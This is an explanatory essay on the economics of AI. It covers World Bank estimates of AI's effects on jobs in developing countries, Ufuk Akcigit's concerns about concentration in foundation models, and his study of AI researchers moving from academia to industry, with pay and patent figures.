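According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, developing countries can benefit from AI in three ways, each more demanding than the last. They can adopt existing tools, such as a program that helps doctors diagnose patients. They can adapt tools to local languages, data and conditions, for example by giving farmers advice through voice calls on basic phones. Or they can advance the technology by building the most powerful models and the data centers to run them. The Bank expects the largest benefits from adapting and considers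 advancing unrealistic for most developing countries in the near future.

The World Bank (2026) also estimated how many jobs generative AI could affect:

| Share of existing jobs | Developing countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| At risk of automation | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Could become meaningfully more productive | 16.2% | 18.7% |

In developing countries, 3.6 jobs could benefit from AI for every job at risk, compared with 1.3 in rich countries. The difference is probably partly because fewer people in poor countries do the office work that AI can automate, which isn't much of an advantage. The 16.2% is also only a potential gain. In sub-Saharan Africa, nearly a third of rural schools lack reliable electricity and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet access, so a teacher there may be unable to use AI even if it could improve their work.

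The Bank is optimistic partly because of how quickly AI is spreading. It says the steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries and the internet about 20, while middle-income countries produced half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. These comparisons are loose. Trying a website takes far less effort than rebuilding a factory around a steam engine, and half of the traffic is less than middle-income countries' share of the world's population, which is about three-quarters.

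### Two layers of AI

Akcigit sounded more worried on a panel in New Delhi on February 20, 2026, during India's AI summit. A transcript is in Digital Watch's *How AI Drives Innovation and Economic Growth* (2026). He warned the audience not to read too much into the current wave of AI start-ups, because a new general-purpose technology usually brings one. He was more interested in whether newcomers could still displace incumbents later.

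He said AI's effect on competition depends on the part of the industry. In what he called the application layer, where firms use AI to do a job, barriers to entry are low. A small business can now do accounting and marketing that only a large one could afford before, which should help creative destruction. The foundation layer, where companies build the underlying models, needs enormous amounts of computing power, data and talent, so a few firms could come to dominate it. Because everyone who builds applications depends on those firms, a lack of competition among them could spread to the rest of the economy.

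The Bank also warns about dependence on a few suppliers, but it sees an advantage in concentration too. Others have already paid for the expensive models, so a developing country can customize one without spending billions of dollars. This can be true today and Akcigit can still be right about the longer run, because a dominant supplier that sells cheaply now may charge more once its customers have no alternative.

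Akcigit also asked why developing countries had so little entrepreneurship before AI. He said that the best predictor of a firm's size there had been the size of the owner's family, or the number of sons. This is probably because owners who can't rely on the courts to enforce contracts prefer to hire relatives as managers, so their firms stop growing when there are no more relatives to hire. Chatbots won't solve this problem, and Akcigit said AI "will not bring magic" unless governments improve the business environment. The Bank similarly thinks that electricity, schools and a good business environment arguably matter even more to AI's benefits than computing power and data.

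The Digital Watch transcript misnames some of the speakers. It attributes Akcigit's figures on AI scientists to Iqbal Dhaliwal, of the poverty research center J-PAL. It also attributes to Akcigit a warning about the loss of entry-level jobs in Indian cities such as Gurgaon that is evidently Dhaliwal's, and the site's machine-written summary repeats the mistake. When the moderator asked what people in 2035 would regret not having dealt with, Akcigit almost certainly answered market concentration. He expected the clearest improvements in health care and education.

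### Where the AI researchers went

Much of Akcigit's evidence about the foundation layer concerns researchers. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States from 2001 to 2021. The title plays on "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper in which Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots.

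The economists matched people who had published academic papers to US Census records of their jobs and pay. Earlier studies had mostly relied on publications, so they lost track of people who left academia and stopped publishing. Researchers count as working in AI if the field they have published in most is AI or a closely related one, such as computer vision or data science. "Industry" covers every employer outside higher education and a few similar schools, so it includes hospitals as well as technology companies.

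By this definition, industry employed 48% of AI researchers in 2001 and 68% in 2019. The table compares the two groups at the start and end of the period, with pay in 2015 dollars.

| | Academia, about 2000 | Academia, about 2020 | Industry, about 2000 | Industry, about 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in the data | 3,800 | 12,000 | 3,500 | 22,500 |
| Pay at the top 1% mark | $301,000 | $392,000 | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
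| Median age | 42 | 42 | 39 | 37 |
| Share who are women | 16% | 29% | 19% | 23% |

The first row shows that, despite the "brain drain," universities had about three times as many AI researchers at the end as at the start. Their share fell relative to industry's because the number in industry grew more than sixfold. The US-born share of AI researchers in industry also fell, from 51% in the first decade to 45% in the second, with more coming from China and India, but the number of US-born researchers there more than doubled.

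The pay figures are the threshold for the top 1%, so the very best paid earn more. They also exclude unexercised stock options. The gap between industry and academia at this level grew fivefold, from $294,000 to about $1.5 million. Among scientists in all fields, the same gap grew by only 75%.

Average pay for AI researchers at universities fell by 22% after inflation, while average pay for academic scientists as a whole barely changed. Akcigit and colleagues think the difference probably reflects a growing number of doctoral students and part-time teachers in AI, so a typical professor may not have taken a 22% cut.

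Top pay in industry began to rise sharply in the early 2010s, around the time that a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The share of academic AI researchers under 40 who left for industry also rose, from about 4.4% in 2010 to about 6.6% in 2021. After the transformer paper of 2017, the share of these younger researchers moving to incumbent firms each year rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the share moving to other firms stayed flat.

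Some of the apparent shift toward incumbents could come from large technology companies turning 20, because the study defines an incumbent as a firm at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. Google, for example, dates from 1998. Depending on how the Census Bureau measures a firm's age, a researcher who joined Google in 2017 might count as going to a younger firm, and one who joined in 2019 as going to an incumbent. The rise in departures would be real either way.

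### What changes when a researcher leaves

To see how moving to industry affects a researcher's work, Akcigit and colleagues compared people who left academia for industry with people who moved between academic jobs. Both groups had chosen to change jobs, so they are more alike than people who left academia and people who stayed in their jobs would be. The study counted only those leavers who remained in industry for several years, so the results describe lasting moves.

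Three years after the move, the leavers were publishing 65% fewer papers a year relative to the comparison group, receiving 530% more patents and earning 63% more. The equivalent pay premium for scientists in all fields was 23%.

The 530% rise in patents sounds larger than it is because it starts from almost nothing. Before they moved, the leavers averaged about 2.1 papers and 0.06 patents a year, or one patent every 17 years. After the move, they average about 0.7 papers and 0.38 patents a year, or one patent every two to three years. The patent estimate is also imprecise. Based on the study's standard errors, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a doubling to an eighteenfold rise. The estimated fall in papers is much more precise, with a range of roughly 57% to 71%.

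The comparison group is reasonable but imperfect. Those who stayed in academia were already publishing more, about 3.4 papers a year, but the two groups' output followed similar trends before the move, which supports the comparison. People who were about to lose interest in publishing may have been more likely to choose industry, in which case the move itself would explain only part of the fall in publications. Companies also patent things that a professor would publish, so more patents need not mean more inventions.

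The study probably understates how strongly industry attracts academic AI researchers, because its data have two gaps. The job records omit consulting income, which US employers report on a separate tax form. Even without it, the share of academic AI researchers with a second job outside academia rose from 9.9% before 2017 to 11.5% afterwards. The data also end in 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released and competition for AI talent became much fiercer.

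### Does it matter where they work?

Akcigit had already presented this research in August 2025 at Jackson Hole, the yearly meeting of central bankers and economists in Wyoming. According to the Kansas City Fed's *General Discussion*, Chad Syverson, a productivity economist at Chicago, agreed that university research was important but doubted that researchers' move to industry was clearly inefficient. He said they might be more productive there, at least for a time, because companies have resources that universities lack.

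Akcigit replied that he was concerned about how slowly universities change, as well as high salaries in industry. He feared universities would understand what was happening too late to respond, and suggested they consider joint appointments, more freedom to consult and better research infrastructure. He added that when scientists move to industry they publish less and patent more, so fewer people can build on their work. He thought taxpayer support was easiest to defend for basic research, whose benefits spread well beyond whoever pays for it.

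The two economists were partly talking about different things, Syverson about what a researcher produces for an employer and Akcigit about spillovers to everyone else. A company's willingness to pay $2 million is good evidence of a researcher's value to the company but weak evidence of the spillovers. If university research has large spillovers, the market can send too many researchers to industry even when each is more productive there.

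But it isn't clear that industry research has small spillovers. The transformer paper came from a company, which published it for anyone to use, and few academic papers of the period have been as influential. Industry's share of all AI papers also rose over the two decades, from 27% to 32%, although its share of researchers rose much more. Syverson's question remains open because Akcigit and colleagues don't try to work out the best division of researchers between universities and companies, which would require a model of how each produces knowledge.

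In New Delhi six months later, Akcigit made a stronger claim for universities, saying they would be the fundamental players in keeping the foundation layer of AI contestable, or open to new competitors. This is hard to reconcile with his study's finding that few academic institutions can afford the computing power that frontier research now needs. Universities could still help by training people newcomers can hire and publishing ideas newcomers can use. The study also suggests that public computing facilities and access to data may matter as much as traditional research subsidies.

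In the study's conclusion, Akcigit and colleagues write that universities are well placed to do long-term research on AI "robustness, alignment, and safety", which companies may neglect because of commercial incentives. (Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.) They also value universities as independent evaluators of AI. The argument is plausible, but their data don't show who does safety research or whether companies neglect it.

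At Jackson Hole, Akcigit used Geoffrey Hinton to illustrate the value of independence, arguing that industry can limit what a scientist discloses, whatever the subject. Hinton's field had grown through open science, and he joined Google in 2013 after selling it a start-up that came out of his university laboratory. Hinton later left, partly to speak more freely.

### Young firms and old small ones

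The other challenge at Jackson Hole came from Şebnem Kalemli-Özcan, an economist who works on finance and the macroeconomy. Akcigit had shown that very small American firms relied heavily on debt and began to default when the Federal Reserve raised interest rates. Kalemli-Özcan asked whether these firms should have started at all. She argued that an entrepreneur with a truly new idea should raise money by selling shares, and that higher interest rates might be helping creative destruction by removing firms that had borrowed instead.

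Akcigit partly agreed. He said economists had worried before the pandemic that low interest rates were keeping unproductive "zombie" firms alive, and he didn't claim that every small business was efficient. But a small firm that is 20 years old is unlikely to grow, while a one-year-old firm might. The most promising young firms also tend to depend most on outside money because they are trying to expand quickly, so when credit tightens they can suffer more than weaker firms with no plans to grow.

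His argument fits his earlier work with Acemoglu, in which young firms tended to be better innovators. It also implies that policies for "small business" in general are poorly targeted. However, he acknowledged that the size of the effect depends on the mechanism an economist estimates, and that researchers had not yet studied small firms in enough detail. The data he described could eventually show which firms failed when rates rose and how good they were.

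Young firms are also central to what he expects from AI. Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist and former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, asked the panel how much AI would raise productivity. Akcigit declined to give a number because the uncertainty was "enormous". He said that in the near term AI will make some workers more efficient and some tasks obsolete, and that most of the debate is about these effects. He expects the larger gains to come later, from products and tasks that nobody can yet specify and that young, unexpected entrepreneurs often create.

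He worried that this source of growth was weakening. Many founders now build technology that complements an incumbent's products, hoping the incumbent will buy them out, and some incumbents may buy young firms to get rid of a future rival. He also cited his earlier research, in which inventors who moved from a small firm to a large incumbent were paid much more but became less innovative by his measures.

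But blocking sales to Google or Microsoft could leave fewer young AI firms to protect, because the chance of such a sale is one of the main reasons people start these companies and investors back them. Whether buyouts slow innovation overall depends on how many of the acquired firms would otherwise have grown into serious competitors, and the Jackson Hole discussion produced no estimate of that number.
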